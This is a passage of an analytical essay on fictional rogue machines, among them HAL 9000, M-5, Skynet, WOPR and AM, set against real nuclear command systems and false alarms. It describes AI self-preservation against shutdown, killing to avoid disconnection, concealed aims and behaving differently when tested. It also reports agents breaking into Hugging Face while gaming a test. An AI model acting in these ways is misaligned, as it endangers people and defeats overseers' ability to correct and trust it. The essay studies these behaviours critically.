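No state is known to have given a machine the power that Colossus has. The closest real system is probably the Soviet Union's Perimeter, often called the "Dead Hand", which went into service in the mid-1980s. The leadership could switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the military command, it would pass authority to a small crew in a deep bunker, who could send launch orders to the remaining missiles. David Hoffman reports in *The Dead Hand* (2009) that the Soviets considered a fully automatic version but rejected it.

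Perimeter addressed the worry that leaders might be dead or hesitate, while still leaving people some part in the decision. It also gave leaders a reason to wait and see whether a warning was real before firing, which was a considerable benefit because there had been many false alarms. But the Soviet government kept it secret, as Kubrick's Soviets had kept theirs, so it could do little to deter an enemy who didn't know it existed.

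Nuclear states have since publicly promised to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France made this promise for every step critical to such a decision. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision, in China's first shared statement on the subject. A US defence law passed the following month made it American policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of building AI into nuclear command systems, but the United States and Russia voted against it.

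The Lima statement rules out what Jones's President does. It matters that two rivals made it together, because fear of what the other side might be building is a large part of why anyone would want a Colossus. But the statement is a single sentence and provides no way to check that either side keeps to it. Inspecting another country's launch software would reveal some of its most closely guarded secrets, so verification will be hard even if both governments want it.

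Its wording also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the systems that detect an attack, judge how serious it is and give a president a short list of options. A president with ten minutes to choose and no independent way to check the warning could have formal control of a decision that a machine had largely made. The 2022 undertaking is stronger here because it includes the steps that inform the decision. Either promise could be tested by asking whether a president could realistically disagree with the machine, and how often officials practise doing so.

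## Machines that disobey for hidden reasons in 2001 and Westworld

Colossus tells people what it wants and what will happen if they refuse. HAL 9000, the computer that runs a spaceship in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), stays polite and apparently loyal until it starts killing the crew, and people still disagree about why. HAL is the best-known fictional case of opacity, which means that a machine's makers cannot explain its behavior.

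An opaque machine may disobey for several reasons that look alike from outside. It may malfunction, so that some part or program fails to do what its designers intended. It may work as designed but have conflicting orders, so that it must break at least one. It may also disobey to preserve itself, by stopping people from switching it off or changing it. It can do this without fearing death, because a machine that is off cannot finish any task.

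The remedies also differ. Engineers can repair a broken part, but repairs don't help if a machine's orders conflict. Somebody has to withdraw one of the orders. If a machine is protecting itself, even discussing a repair in front of it may be dangerous.

### What HAL does

The ship *Discovery* is on its way to Jupiter with two astronauts awake, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, and three scientists in hibernation. The computer HAL controls every system on board, including life support. In a television interview it says that no computer of its type "has ever made a mistake or distorted information". Filmsite's *2001*, a detailed synopsis, points out that before the trouble starts, HAL describes one of its own moves in a chess game from the wrong side of the board. Poole doesn't notice, and he resigns after a brief pause because HAL has told him that his position is lost.

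HAL then asks Bowman whether he has doubts about the mission. It mentions rumours of something dug up on the Moon and says it never much believed them. Bowman guesses that HAL is preparing a report on the crew's psychology, and HAL agrees. Moments later it reports a fault in the AE-35 unit, part of the antenna that keeps the ship in touch with Earth, and predicts the unit will fail within 72 hours.

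Bowman replaces the unit, tests the old one and finds nothing wrong with it. HAL says this is puzzling and suggests putting the unit back and letting it fail, to trace the cause. But a twin 9000 computer at Mission Control on Earth has studied the same data and concluded that HAL's prediction is wrong. When Bowman asks HAL to explain the disagreement, HAL blames human error.

The astronauts shut themselves in a small space pod to talk in private. They give HAL an order to make sure it can't hear them, and it doesn't respond. They agree to put the unit back and, if it doesn't fail, to disconnect HAL's higher functions while leaving the automatic systems running. Bowman wonders what HAL would think of this, since nobody has ever disconnected a 9000. HAL watches through the pod's window and reads their lips.

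When Poole goes outside with the unit, HAL uses Poole's pod to attack him and send him spinning into space. Bowman takes another pod to recover the body, without his helmet. While he is away, HAL shuts off life support to the three scientists, and a warning on the ship's screens reads "computer malfunction", as it presumably would have after an accident.

HAL refuses to let Bowman back in, saying that the mission is too important for him to jeopardise and that it cannot allow him to disconnect it. Bowman gets in through an emergency airlock and removes HAL's modules one at a time. HAL promises that its work will return to normal, says it is afraid, and sings a song it learned early in its existence. A recorded briefing then starts to play, and Bowman learns that the Moon discovery was real and that only HAL, of those on board, knew about it during the voyage.

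### What Clarke and Kubrick said

Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote the screenplay with Kubrick, explains much more in his novel of the same name, published two months after the film opened. According to LitCharts' *2001*, a study guide, HAL's existence centers on the mission, and having to hide the mission's purpose from Bowman and Poole causes HAL's errors. In the novel, HAL suffers from a "conflict between truth, and concealment of truth", and would deny its mistakes if anyone pointed them out.

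Clarke also explains why HAL chooses the antenna. Mission Control monitors HAL's work through the link with Earth, which HAL has come to feel as the voice of a conscience it can't fully obey. It tries to break the link without admitting this even to itself. HAL might still have coped if the crew hadn't threatened to disconnect it. Because HAL has never slept, it doesn't know that waking up again is possible. In the novel, then, the conflict causes errors, the errors lead people to threaten HAL, and HAL kills to defend itself.

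The sequel, *2010* (a novel by Clarke in 1982 and a film in 1984), gives a simpler account. HAL's designer, Dr Chandra, finds that HAL was instructed to process information without distortion or concealment, but also to keep the Moon discovery secret. *2001*, an essay on a University of Southern California site, quotes Chandra as saying in the film, "HAL was told to lie by people who find it easy to lie." HAL didn't know how to lie, Chandra says, and became paranoid. Killing the crew would resolve the contradiction because HAL would have nobody left to deceive.

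Kubrick, who had consulted scientists while making the film, instead emphasized HAL's emotions. In Gelmis's *The Film Director as Superstar*, he says that HAL had an "acute emotional crisis" when faced with signs that it could be wrong. Kubrick thought that a computer more intelligent than people and able to learn from experience would inevitably develop something like emotions. He thought it could become as hard to understand as a human being and could have a nervous breakdown.

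Kubrick also left explanations out on purpose. Archives Hub's *Stanley Kubrick* describes a draft script in which a second HAL, meant to explain the first one's behaviour, tells Bowman that the first has become "dangerously unreliable". The Take's *Why Does HAL Breakdown and Become Hostile to Humans in "2001"?* notes that early drafts also suggested HAL had orders to withhold information, so Clarke did not invent the secrecy explanation for the sequel. The finished film contains only pieces of that explanation. HAL boasts that its type never distorts information, and the briefing shows that HAL was keeping a secret, but no character connects the two.

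The film also never settles whether the antenna unit would have failed as HAL predicted, because HAL kills Poole before he can put it back. Kubrick seems to have been content with that. Kloman's April 1968 interview, *In 2001, Will Love Be a Seven-letter Word?*, quotes him as saying that the film's meaning lies on a "visceral, psychological level" and not in a literal explanation.

### Which explanation fits the scenes

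The twin computer's disagreement is the best evidence of a malfunction. Two machines of the same design should reach the same answer from the same data, so something about HAL must have changed. But the comparison doesn't show whether a part has broken or months of keeping a secret have affected HAL's judgement. It would also miss any fault that both machines shared. If Mission Control had given the twin the same contradictory orders, both computers might have given the same wrong answer.

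A broken part doesn't explain the killings, which are well timed and serve an obvious purpose. Kubrick's idea of a breakdown explains more, because it accounts for HAL's insistence that any error must be human. In *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, an essay that first appeared in the 1990s, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2020) calls the premise that HAL can't make mistakes the weakest point in Clarke's story. HAL works partly by heuristics, short cuts that save time by not checking every possibility, and any such method must sometimes go wrong. If the crew and HAL had expected occasional mistakes, the crew would have been less alarmed by one and HAL would have had less to be ashamed of.

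HAL's suggestion to put the unit back is hard to reconcile with Kubrick's account, because doing so would expose HAL's mistake. Bowman makes this point in the pod, and Poole replies that the suggestion proves HAL's honesty only if HAL knows it is wrong. HAL may sincerely believe its prediction, or it may want an astronaut outside the ship, and the crew cannot tell which from what they can see.

The conflict between HAL's orders explains the timing of its first error. HAL reports the fault just after sounding Bowman out about the secret. HAL lies when it says it never much believed the rumours, since it knows what was on the Moon. This counts against Chandra's claim that HAL doesn't know how to lie. Perhaps HAL hopes that Bowman will guess the truth and spare it further lies.

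The conflict is a weaker explanation for HAL's murder of the scientists. In Clarke's novel they already know the secret, so HAL conceals nothing by killing them. Bowman and Poole were also due to learn the truth when they arrived, so HAL only had to wait for the conflict to end.

Self-preservation explains these murders much better. HAL commits them after reading the astronauts' lips, and the sleeping scientists could have helped Bowman disconnect it. HAL says it is acting to prevent the disconnection. Its other reason, the importance of the mission, may amount to the same thing, because HAL can't complete the mission once it is off. But self-preservation can't easily explain the original fault report, because nobody had threatened HAL yet.

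*2010* also suggests that survival isn't HAL's highest aim. Chandra tells HAL that it will probably be destroyed if it helps the humans escape, and HAL helps them anyway. This is weak evidence about HAL in *2001*, because Clarke wrote the sequel fourteen years later and HAL was no longer keeping a secret from the people who needed its help.

Clarke's sequence in the novel therefore fits best, since each explanation covers the part of the story it suits. The astronauts could not have worked this out in the pod, because they knew only that HAL had made a doubtful prediction and wouldn't admit it. They prepared for a malfunction, and their plan was sensible for one. But HAL was bent on protecting itself, and it learned from the plan exactly when to act.

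In the novel, even Poole's death is ambiguous at first. According to LitCharts, Bowman doesn't want to believe it was murder but can't rule it out. He asks for manual control of the hibernation system so that he can wake the others. HAL refuses, citing a subroutine that lets it take command if the crew is incapacitated, which makes its mutiny look like obedience to a rule.

Officials on Earth knew that HAL was hiding the mission's purpose from the crew, and they could have lifted the order when HAL began to behave oddly. In the film, Mission Control never mentions the order. HAL was therefore harder to understand partly because people were keeping secrets, which a better computer design would not have corrected.

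The explanation also affects how much blame HAL deserves. Dennett thinks that an emotional breakdown would reduce its responsibility, as it does for people, and that a threat to its existence might justify self-defence. He compares disconnection to putting someone in a coma against their will, because Bowman removes the memory modules without destroying them. He adds that if HAL didn't understand how this differs from death, its trainers may be partly to blame. If HAL had expected to wake up again, it would have had less reason to kill anyone, though it might still have objected to missing the mission.

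### The M-5 computer

The *Star Trek* episode "The Ultimate Computer" aired on 8 March 1968, less than a month before the premiere of *2001*. In it, the inventor Richard Daystrom installs a computer called the M-5 on the starship *Enterprise* to replace most of the crew. The M-5 handles the ship very well in a mock attack, then destroys a harmless unmanned freighter. When Captain Kirk tries to switch it off, it protects itself with a force field, and a crewman dies trying to cut its power. In a war game with four other starships, it fires at full strength and kills everyone on one of them.

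After the trouble starts, Daystrom reveals that he copied patterns of his own mind into the machine. He wants the M-5 to take over dangerous work so that people no longer have to die in space, and he is desperate for it to succeed. The other officers had not known about the copied patterns, the computer's most important feature. As in *2001*, the machine is hard to understand partly because a person withheld information.

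The M-5 doesn't hide its disobedience, however, and Kirk finds out what it wants by asking. It tells him that it must survive so that it can protect people. Kirk points out that it has killed people and that the penalty for murder is death. The M-5 accepts this and shuts itself down.

The *Star Trek* episode "The Ultimate Computer" is much more hopeful than *2001*, but its hope depends on the M-5 answering honestly and caring whether it has done wrong. The M-5 apparently got its conscience from its designer, Daystrom, along with his fear of failure. HAL also answers questions readily, but some of its answers are false. Questioning a machine can reveal its reasons only if it knows them and is willing to share them.

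### The engineers of Westworld

In Michael Crichton's film *Westworld* (1973), nobody finds out why the machines turn on people. Guests at an expensive resort act out adventures among lifelike robots in Roman, medieval and Wild West settings. They can shoot a robot gunslinger as often as they like, but their guns won't fire at anything with a warm body. Staff collect the damaged robots and repair them overnight.

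Breakdowns become more common and spread from one part of the resort to another. The chief supervisor compares the pattern to an infectious disease, but his colleagues find it hard to believe that machines can be sick. He answers that the machines are almost as complicated as living organisms, that other computers designed some of them, and that "we don't know exactly how they work."

Then a robot snake bites a guest, and a robot servant refuses another guest's advances. The staff decide to admit no new visitors but let the current ones finish their holidays. A robot knight kills a guest with a sword, and the gunslinger shoots another guest and hunts that man's friend across the resort. When the staff cut the power, the robots keep running on reserve power, while the control room's doors lock and the staff suffocate inside.

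Asimov's Machines also came from a chain of computers designing computers, but Calvin trusted them because she believed that the First Law had survived each redesign. The staff in *Westworld* have no such theory. Their records of the breakdowns show that something is getting worse, but the staff can't predict from them what the robots will do next.

The managers in Westworld could have closed the resort without knowing why the robots were failing. Doctors isolate patients before they have identified an infection, and a rising failure rate among armed robots would surely justify a similar precaution. Instead the managers keep the resort open because nobody can prove that the guests are in danger. Their decision would have been just as bad if the cause had been a simple wiring fault.

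### A refusal with a good reason in Demon Seed

Proteus IV, the computer in Donald Cammell's film *Demon Seed* (1977), based on a 1973 novel by Dean Koontz, explains its disobedience. It makes rapid progress on a treatment for leukaemia, but when its sponsors then ask for a plan to mine the ocean floor, it refuses because the mining would destroy sea life. Proteus understands the order and objects to it on moral grounds that many viewers would share, so its refusal is neither a malfunction nor obviously self-preservation.

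But Proteus has also asked its designer, Alex Harris, for a terminal through which it can study people, and Harris has refused. Proteus secretly takes over a terminal in his house, imprisons his wife Susan and forces her to bear a child that will carry its mind. Its refusal to plan the mine does not suggest that it would do any of this. People who knew only of that refusal might have trusted Proteus with more freedom because they admired its concern for the oceans, or might have thought that its insubordination was confined to mining.

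*Demon Seed* therefore adds to the other stories the difficulty that a machine can state one of its aims truthfully while concealing another. Its makers may be able to explain a particular decision and still not know what else the machine will do.

The older stories mostly gave people clearer signs of danger. The managers in Čapek's *R.U.R.* saw robots throw down their work and gnash their teeth, and Forster's people heard the Machine wearing out. In *2001*, HAL does nearly everything well, and its one apparent mistake is predicting the failure of an antenna part that still works. The danger is harder to notice than an open revolt because HAL's good performance gives the crew a reason to keep relying on it while they investigate.

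### How well developers can explain a real model

Developers of language models do not write the rules that a model follows. The model acquires its methods in training, so its makers, like Westworld's staff, may not know exactly how it works, even though no other computer designed it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic traced the internal steps by which the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku arrived at its answers. Their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it showed only part of what the model was doing.

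In one example, a language model added 36 and 59. It estimated the size of the answer along one path, worked out the last digit along another, and combined them to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1. The model had probably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and had learned to do addition separately. Its account was wrong, but there is no reason to think it was trying to deceive anyone. Clarke's HAL would similarly deny its mistakes because it can't observe what is going wrong inside it.

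The finding supports the supervisor in *Westworld*, since the company that built the model could not explain most of the answers its researchers examined. It is less clear how far the figure of a quarter applies to everyday use or other systems, because the researchers chose the prompts and tested one method on one model in 2025. Both the tools and the models have improved since then.

Developers can also find causes in a way that Bowman and Poole could not, by running the same model thousands of times and changing one thing at a time. Engineers could have ordered one copy of HAL to keep the secret, given another copy no such order, and compared their errors. If only the first copy had reported imaginary faults, the engineers would have had good evidence that conflicting orders were the cause, even without understanding HAL's internal workings.

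Self-preservation would be harder to find by testing. Researchers have run tests in which AI models resist replacement, but a capable model may behave differently if it realises it is being tested. HAL gave the astronauts no sign that it had understood their conversation in the pod, and a copy of HAL on Earth might have been just as careful in front of its engineers.

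## Mistaken and hostile war machines in WarGames and The Terminator

The computers in John Badham's film *WarGames* (1983) and James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984) can kill almost everyone, not just a ship's crew as HAL can, because the American military has connected them to its nuclear missiles. The computer in *WarGames* mistakes a game for a war, while Skynet, in *The Terminator*, decides to exterminate humanity. *WarGames* explains in its first scenes why anyone would give a computer control of the missiles. *The Terminator* covers that decision in a single phrase.

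### The captain who does not turn his key

At the start of *WarGames*, two Air Force officers in an underground launch centre receive an order, with the correct codes, to fire missiles at the Soviet Union. They must turn their keys together, so neither can start a war alone. The captain wants to speak to someone before he kills millions of people, so he picks up the phone, against procedure, but can't reach anyone. He still doesn't turn his key when his deputy points a pistol at him.

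In WarGames, 22% of missile commanders fail to launch when they receive an order that is secretly a test. At NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command, the engineer John McKittrick proposes replacing the crews with a computer. He says a surprise attack would leave the President about six minutes, barely enough time to decide. General Beringer, who trusts his men, objects. McKittrick complains that crews refuse to turn their keys when the computers tell them to, and a visiting official corrects him, saying he must mean when the President tells them to. McKittrick replies that the President will probably follow the computer's plan anyway.

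The computer, WOPR (War Operation Plan Response), fights the Third World War over and over as a game, using current information about both sides. It counts the dead and looks for ways to improve its score. McKittrick wins the argument, and engineers take the crews out of the silos.

The 22% refusal rate is weaker evidence than McKittrick thinks. As with Colossus, deterrence works if retaliation is likely, even if it isn't certain, and 78% is very likely. McKittrick can't argue that more crews would refuse in a real war, because these crews believed the war was real. He also leaves out that if the order is a mistake, every captain who insists on a phone call saves a great many lives.

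### A game that looks like a war

In WarGames, David Lightman, a Seattle schoolboy, is looking for a computer-game company in California and has his computer dial every number in Sunnyvale. One of the numbers connects him to WOPR, a military computer. He guesses the password, which is the name of the dead son of Stephen Falken, the program's designer. From a list of games that includes chess and poker, David picks "Global Thermonuclear War", takes the Soviet side and targets American cities. The film later led President Ronald Reagan to ask whether such a break-in could really happen.

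Soviet missiles appear on the big screens at NORAD. The staff soon discover that the missiles are simulated, and David breaks the connection. But WOPR keeps trying to win over the next few days. When David asks it whether this is a game or real, it asks him what the difference is. It shows nonexistent Soviet bombers and submarines on NORAD's screens, and the officers raise the level of alert.

WOPR plays war games all day and hardly distinguishes them from real war. It receives numbers about missiles and cities and chooses moves that improve a score, and nobody has given it a reason to treat launching real missiles as anything but another move. This confusion would have been harmless if its builders had not connected WOPR to the screens officers use to detect attacks, and then to the missiles.

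The officers add to the mistake by trusting WOPR's reports. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for people's tendency to accept what an automatic system reports, even when other evidence contradicts it. McKittrick knows that WOPR has already produced one false attack, yet when the alerts continue he suspects that David is working for the Soviets. The reviewer Robert Denerstein's complaint that the adults in the film don't ask the obvious questions is a fair criticism of the plot, but the officers have only minutes to act while their screen shows incoming missiles, and they know that if they hesitate over a real attack they could lose the ability to respond.

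Falken tells General Beringer that the Soviets would have no reason to launch everything without provocation, knowing that America would destroy them in return. He urges him to wait and see whether anything explodes. Beringer stays on the line to three bases that the missiles should have hit, and people at all three answer.

### What tic-tac-toe teaches the computer

WOPR then tries to launch the missiles itself, guessing the launch codes one character at a time. The officers can't turn it off, because the silos are set to fire if it shuts down, on the assumption that an enemy has destroyed NORAD. This is another case of irrevocable delegation, though its builders apparently didn't intend it.

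Falken has said that he could never teach the program futility, the idea that some games aren't worth playing. He and David set it to play tic-tac-toe against itself. The game always ends in a draw if neither player makes a mistake. After a long run of draws, WOPR tries all its plans for nuclear war, finds no winner in any of them and stops. It concludes that "the only winning move is not to play" and offers Falken a game of chess.

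WOPR's lesson that the only winning move is not to play doesn't quite follow from tic-tac-toe. Players who draw at tic-tac-toe lose nothing, so they have no reason to prefer not playing, whereas a nuclear war without a winner leaves hundreds of millions dead. WOPR can apply the lesson to war only if its score already counts those deaths as a loss, and in that case it is odd that it needed tic-tac-toe to reach this conclusion.

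The happy ending also depends on the simulations' results. WOPR learns that it can't win, not that killing people is wrong or that this war is real. If one of its plans had shown a surprise attack giving the United States a clear victory, the same reasoning would have led it to recommend that attack. The plans also depend on guesses about how many weapons would work and what the Soviets would do, so a small change in those guesses could turn a draw into a win.

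The computer ends up refusing to launch, as the captain did in the first scene, which McKittrick would presumably have to count as another failure.

### Obedient people in Fail Safe

In Sidney Lumet's film *Fail Safe* (1964), based on a novel by Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler, the accident involves no intelligent computer. An unidentified aircraft appears on the warning screens, and American bombers fly to holding points near Soviet territory. The aircraft turns out to be an off-course airliner and the alert ends, but a fault in the equipment sends one group of bombers the code to attack Moscow. Soviet jamming stops the crews from checking the code by radio.

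When the jamming ends, the President speaks directly to the lead pilot. The pilot ignores him because he was taught that an enemy could imitate the President's voice. The Americans help the Soviets shoot down the bombers, but one gets through. To convince the Soviet leader that the attack was an accident and prevent a full war, the President has an American plane drop nuclear bombs on New York.

In *Fail Safe*, a manufacturer of electronic equipment warns that the machines work too fast for people to catch every error. The officers in *WarGames* have the same difficulty, but the crews in the two films behave in opposite ways. McKittrick's crews won't carry out an order they can't confirm, while the pilots in *Fail Safe* carry out theirs perfectly, and Moscow and New York are destroyed as a result. The pilots' procedure was designed to block enemy deception, but it also blocks a correction.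 A computer following the same rule would do the same thing, so the number of people involved is a poor measure of safety, because people help only if their instructions allow them to doubt what they are told.

### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

Real warning systems have made similar mistakes. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, showed a large Soviet missile attack. Missile crews went on alert, and fighters took off, as did the President's emergency command plane, without him on board. NORAD's officers checked directly with the satellites and radar stations, which had detected nothing, and ended the alert after about six minutes. Test data representing an attack had got into the live warning system. The events of *WarGames* are similar, except that they involve a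 schoolboy and a thinking machine.

On 3 June 1980, the displays at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles and, seconds later, many more. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers kept changing and differed between command posts, and when the duty officers checked with NORAD, they learned that its sensors showed no launches. The cause was a faulty chip worth 46 cents. The system constantly sent test messages with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip turned some of the zeros into twos, so 000 could become 002 or 200. The false alarm happened again three days later.

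The third case came on 26 September 1983, less than four months after *WarGames* opened in the United States. Just after midnight, in a bunker south of Moscow, a new Soviet satellite system reported the launch of one American missile, then four more. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, was supposed to pass the warning up the chain of command but reported a false alarm instead. He reasoned that the Americans would not start a war with only five missiles, he didn't fully trust the new system, and ground radar had found nothing. The system had registered sunlight on high clouds as missile launches.

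Petrov and Falken both judged a warning by asking what a sensible enemy would do. Petrov thought the reported attack was too small to be real, while Falken thought his was too large and unprovoked. This method is unreliable because an enemy might act foolishly, and Petrov later said he had thought the odds were about even that the warning was real. We also don't know whether the Soviet leaders would have fired if he had passed the warning on, since they too could have waited for radar confirmation.

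The Americans in 1980 were better placed than the officers in *WarGames* because they could compare separate sources. Their displays disagreed, which was a sign that something had broken. If the displays had agreed, the same fault would have been more convincing and more dangerous. In the film, WOPR supplies everything on NORAD's screens, so the screens all agree, and Beringer has to telephone bases to get independent information.

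Cameron has recently made an argument much like McKittrick's, though as a warning. GamesRadar+ quotes him telling *Rolling Stone* that he still sees a danger of a "Terminator-style apocalypse" if people combine AI with nuclear weapons. He said that decisions in war have to be so quick that it might take a superintelligence to make them, and that keeping a person involved is only a partial answer because people are fallible and have already come close to starting a nuclear war by mistake. He is right that people make mistakes, and somebody presumably made one with the test data in 1979. But in all three alarms, machines produced the false warning and people rejected it. They needed a few minutes to do so, which a faster system would not have allowed.

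### Skynet's origin in a few lines

*The Terminator* opens with a caption saying that machines rose from the ashes of a nuclear fire and spent decades trying to exterminate mankind. In 2029, with the human resistance about to win, the machines' computer sends a killing machine that looks like a man back to 1984. Its task is to kill Sarah Connor, a waitress, before she can give birth to the resistance leader. A soldier named Kyle Reese follows to protect her.

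Reese tells Sarah about the computer while they hide from the police in a stolen car. In the speech, transcribed in Filmsite's *Franchises of All Time*, he says there was a nuclear war and nobody even knew who started it. "It was the machines, Sarah," he tells her. The defence network computers were new, powerful and "hooked into everything. Trusted to run it all." He has heard that the system "got smart". Then, he says, it "saw all people as a threat", including those on its own side, and chose extermination in a microsecond. In a later police interview, described in Filmsite's *The Terminator (1984)*, he adds that Cyberdyne Systems built the system for Strategic Air Command and NORAD.

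Reese says little more than that. He doesn't say who decided to trust the computer or why, how it became intelligent, or whether anyone tried to stop it. He was born after the war and is repeating what survivors believe, as his "they say" shows.

One likely reason is that Cameron didn't begin with a computer. In the British Film Institute's *The Terminator came to me in a dream*, he said the film came from a fever dream in Rome in 1981 about a chrome skeleton emerging from a fire. Nuclear war seemed to him at the time "very possible, even likely". Skynet connects the dream to nuclear war, since it accounts for both the skeleton and the fire.

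Cameron considered another motive. In an early prose version, Cameron's treatment for *The Terminator* (2020), which a college course site put online decades later, humans are obsolete, and the computer decides to be done with "the folly that was Man" and to create real order and real intelligence on earth. By the fourth draft, dated April 1983 and copied on the website Movie script stuff, Reese's speech is almost the one in the film, and Skynet sees people as dangerous rather than inferior.

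The change makes Skynet easier to understand. The military built it to find and deal with threats, and it still does, but it now counts its own side among them. Colossus also stopped distinguishing between Americans and Soviets, yet it kept both alive because it could control them with threats.

Skynet's choice looks rash by comparison. A nuclear war destroys power stations and factories that a computer needs, and it creates the resistance that eventually defeats Skynet. Shmoop's *The Terminator Technology and Modernization Quotes* finds it odd that the machines keep some prisoners alive to load bodies when they could build machines for the job. Perhaps Skynet had too few machines and had killed most of its workforce too early, as Čapek's robots did.

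The sequel, *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), fills in much of what the first film leaves out. A Terminator explains that Skynet removes human decisions from strategic defence, goes online on 4 August 1997 and learns at a geometric rate. At 2:14 a.m. on 29 August it becomes self-aware, and people panic and try to pull the plug. Skynet then attacks Russia to provoke a counterstrike on the United States, as Fortune (2026) recounts, and three billion people die. Colossus needed a Soviet partner to threaten its own makers, but Skynet needs only a Soviet-style promise to retaliate, which it can trigger at any time and which serves it better the more certain the retaliation is.

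### A computer that hates

The machine in Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) has the same origin but hates people. The United States, the Soviet Union and China each build an underground computer to run a war too complicated for people to manage. One of the computers becomes conscious, absorbs the others and calls itself AM. It kills everyone on earth except four men and a woman, whom it keeps alive and tortures for 109 years.

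AM tells its prisoners at length how much it hates them. Ted, the narrator, thinks it hates them because people gave it a mind and nothing to do with it. It can think, but it can't wander or belong anywhere, so it takes revenge on the species that trapped it. Ted is unreliable because AM has tampered with his mind, but AM's own speech supports his claim that it hates them.

AM's hatred makes it behave very differently from Skynet. AM needs people to hate, so it is furious when Ted and Ellen kill the other prisoners and Ted then kills her. To keep Ted, it turns him into a soft, mouthless creature that can't hurt itself. Skynet wants people dead and would have welcomed the killings. AM's motive is also harder to believe. Nobody designed it to resent confinement, and Ellison doesn't explain why a computer built to plan battles would want to wander.

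### Malice, indifference and fear

Many people who write about AI risk object to stories like these because the machines are hostile. Eden (2016) criticizes Skynet as malevolent and calls the robot uprising a fairy tale in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for the Sapience Project, a London think tank. Eden prefers the machines in *2001* and *Ex Machina*, a 2014 film about an imprisoned robot, because they are subtler and more rational.

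Eden argues that hatred doesn't simply appear in a machine. People expect it to because they imagine the machine as a person, but it is safer to assume that an AI won't develop human emotions unless something puts them there. Eden also argues that a machine doesn't need to hate anyone to do enormous harm. People farm pigs in cramped cages because they like bacon, and hunters wiped out the sea mink without wanting to. A far more intelligent system might give a city as little thought as road builders give an anthill. The physicist Stephen Hawking used a similar example and said that the real risk with AI "isn't malice but competence".

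The second part seems right, so finding Skynet absurd is not a reason to stop worrying. The first part works against AM, but it is much less clear that it works against Skynet. Skynet never expresses hatred in either film, and even the panic in the sequel is felt by the people trying to shut it down. Reese says that the Terminator feels no pity, remorse or fear, which is a fair description of Eden's indifferent machine.

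Skynet's defenders say it acts to survive. *Fortune*, for example, calls its plan to send assassins back in time a "bid for self-preservation". Eden's own report leaves room for this view. It notes that some theorists expect self-preservation to emerge in advanced AI without anyone programming it, though it says one well-known version of the argument rests on several assumptions. Even Yoshua Bengio, who has complained that the *Terminator* films don't fit how people build AI, worries about self-preservation in AI agents.

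This defence has two weaknesses. The attempt to switch Skynet off appears only in the sequel, and in the first film Reese mentions nothing that people did to provoke it. Self-preservation also doesn't explain the scale of the killing. Only a handful of engineers could have switched Skynet off, and it could have stopped them, copied itself elsewhere or behaved well until nobody wanted to try. Killing three billion people makes sense as self-defence only if Skynet counts everyone who might ever become a danger, and thinks it more dangerous to leave them alive than to fight them all.

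A recent incident fits indifference better. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, which found these agents communicating with one another, concluded that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. They apparently had nothing against Hugging Face, which was merely useful to them. WOPR is a closer match than Skynet because it too was trying to do well in a game. But one incident can't show how a much more capable system would behave, or what these agents would have done if somebody had tried to shut them down partway through.

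The difference would matter to survivors. An indifferent machine might leave alone the people who kept clear of it, at least until it needed their land, just as road builders who destroy an anthill don't go looking for the ants that got away. A machine that sees people as a threat has a reason to hide its intentions beforehand and to hunt down the survivors. Skynet's patrols are hunting people in the ruins when Reese is a child.

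## How the stories reached the public and what they changed in opinion

Knowing the idea of a machine takeover, expecting one and fearing one are different, though people arguing about killer robots in films often treat them as the same. A person can know exactly what Skynet does and find it silly, or fear a takeover while thinking it improbable, much as people fear plane crashes. The works from *The Machine Stops* to *The Terminator* clearly spread the idea, but researchers have had much more trouble showing that they made anyone expect or fear a takeover.

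### Forster and Čapek in print, on stage and on air

*The Machine Stops* had few readers at first. Forster published it in a university review in 1909 and reprinted it in 1928 in *The Eternal Moment*, a collection of his stories. The anthology *Modern Short Stories* included it in 1965. In 1973 it appeared in the second volume of *The Science Fiction Hall of Fame*, whose contents members of the Science Fiction Writers of America chose by vote.

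Between those two anthologies, on 6 October 1966, the BBC broadcast a television adaptation in its series *Out of the Unknown*. The adaptation won the main prize at a science fiction film festival in Trieste the next year. But the series ran on BBC2, a new channel that many British homes could not yet receive. For more than half a century, then, the story's audience was mostly Forster's own readers, and later science fiction fans and students.

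Čapek's play spread much faster. *R.U.R.* opened at the National Theatre in Prague in January 1921 and in New York in October 1922, where it ran for 184 performances, and it reached London the following spring. By then it had been translated into about thirty languages. On 11 February 1938 the BBC broadcast a 35-minute version, probably the first science fiction on television, to the few thousand homes around London that had sets. Far more people learned the word "robot" than saw the play, and most of them took it to mean a metal machine, an image Čapek complained about.

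Fritz Lang's *Metropolis* opened in Berlin in January 1927. It earned its studio far less than it cost, and distributors soon cut it heavily. Its robot had nevertheless become one of the best-known images in cinema by 2008, when a nearly complete copy turned up in Buenos Aires.

### What the films earned

The table gives approximate box-office takings in the United States and Canada, without adjusting for inflation.

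| Film | Year | Takings |
|---|---|---|
| *2001: A Space Odyssey* | 1968 | $57 million, including re-releases |
| *Colossus: The Forbin Project* | 1970 | No reliable total; a commercial disappointment |
| *Westworld* | 1973 | $10 million |
| *WarGames* | 1983 | $80 million |
| *The Terminator* | 1984 | $38 million |

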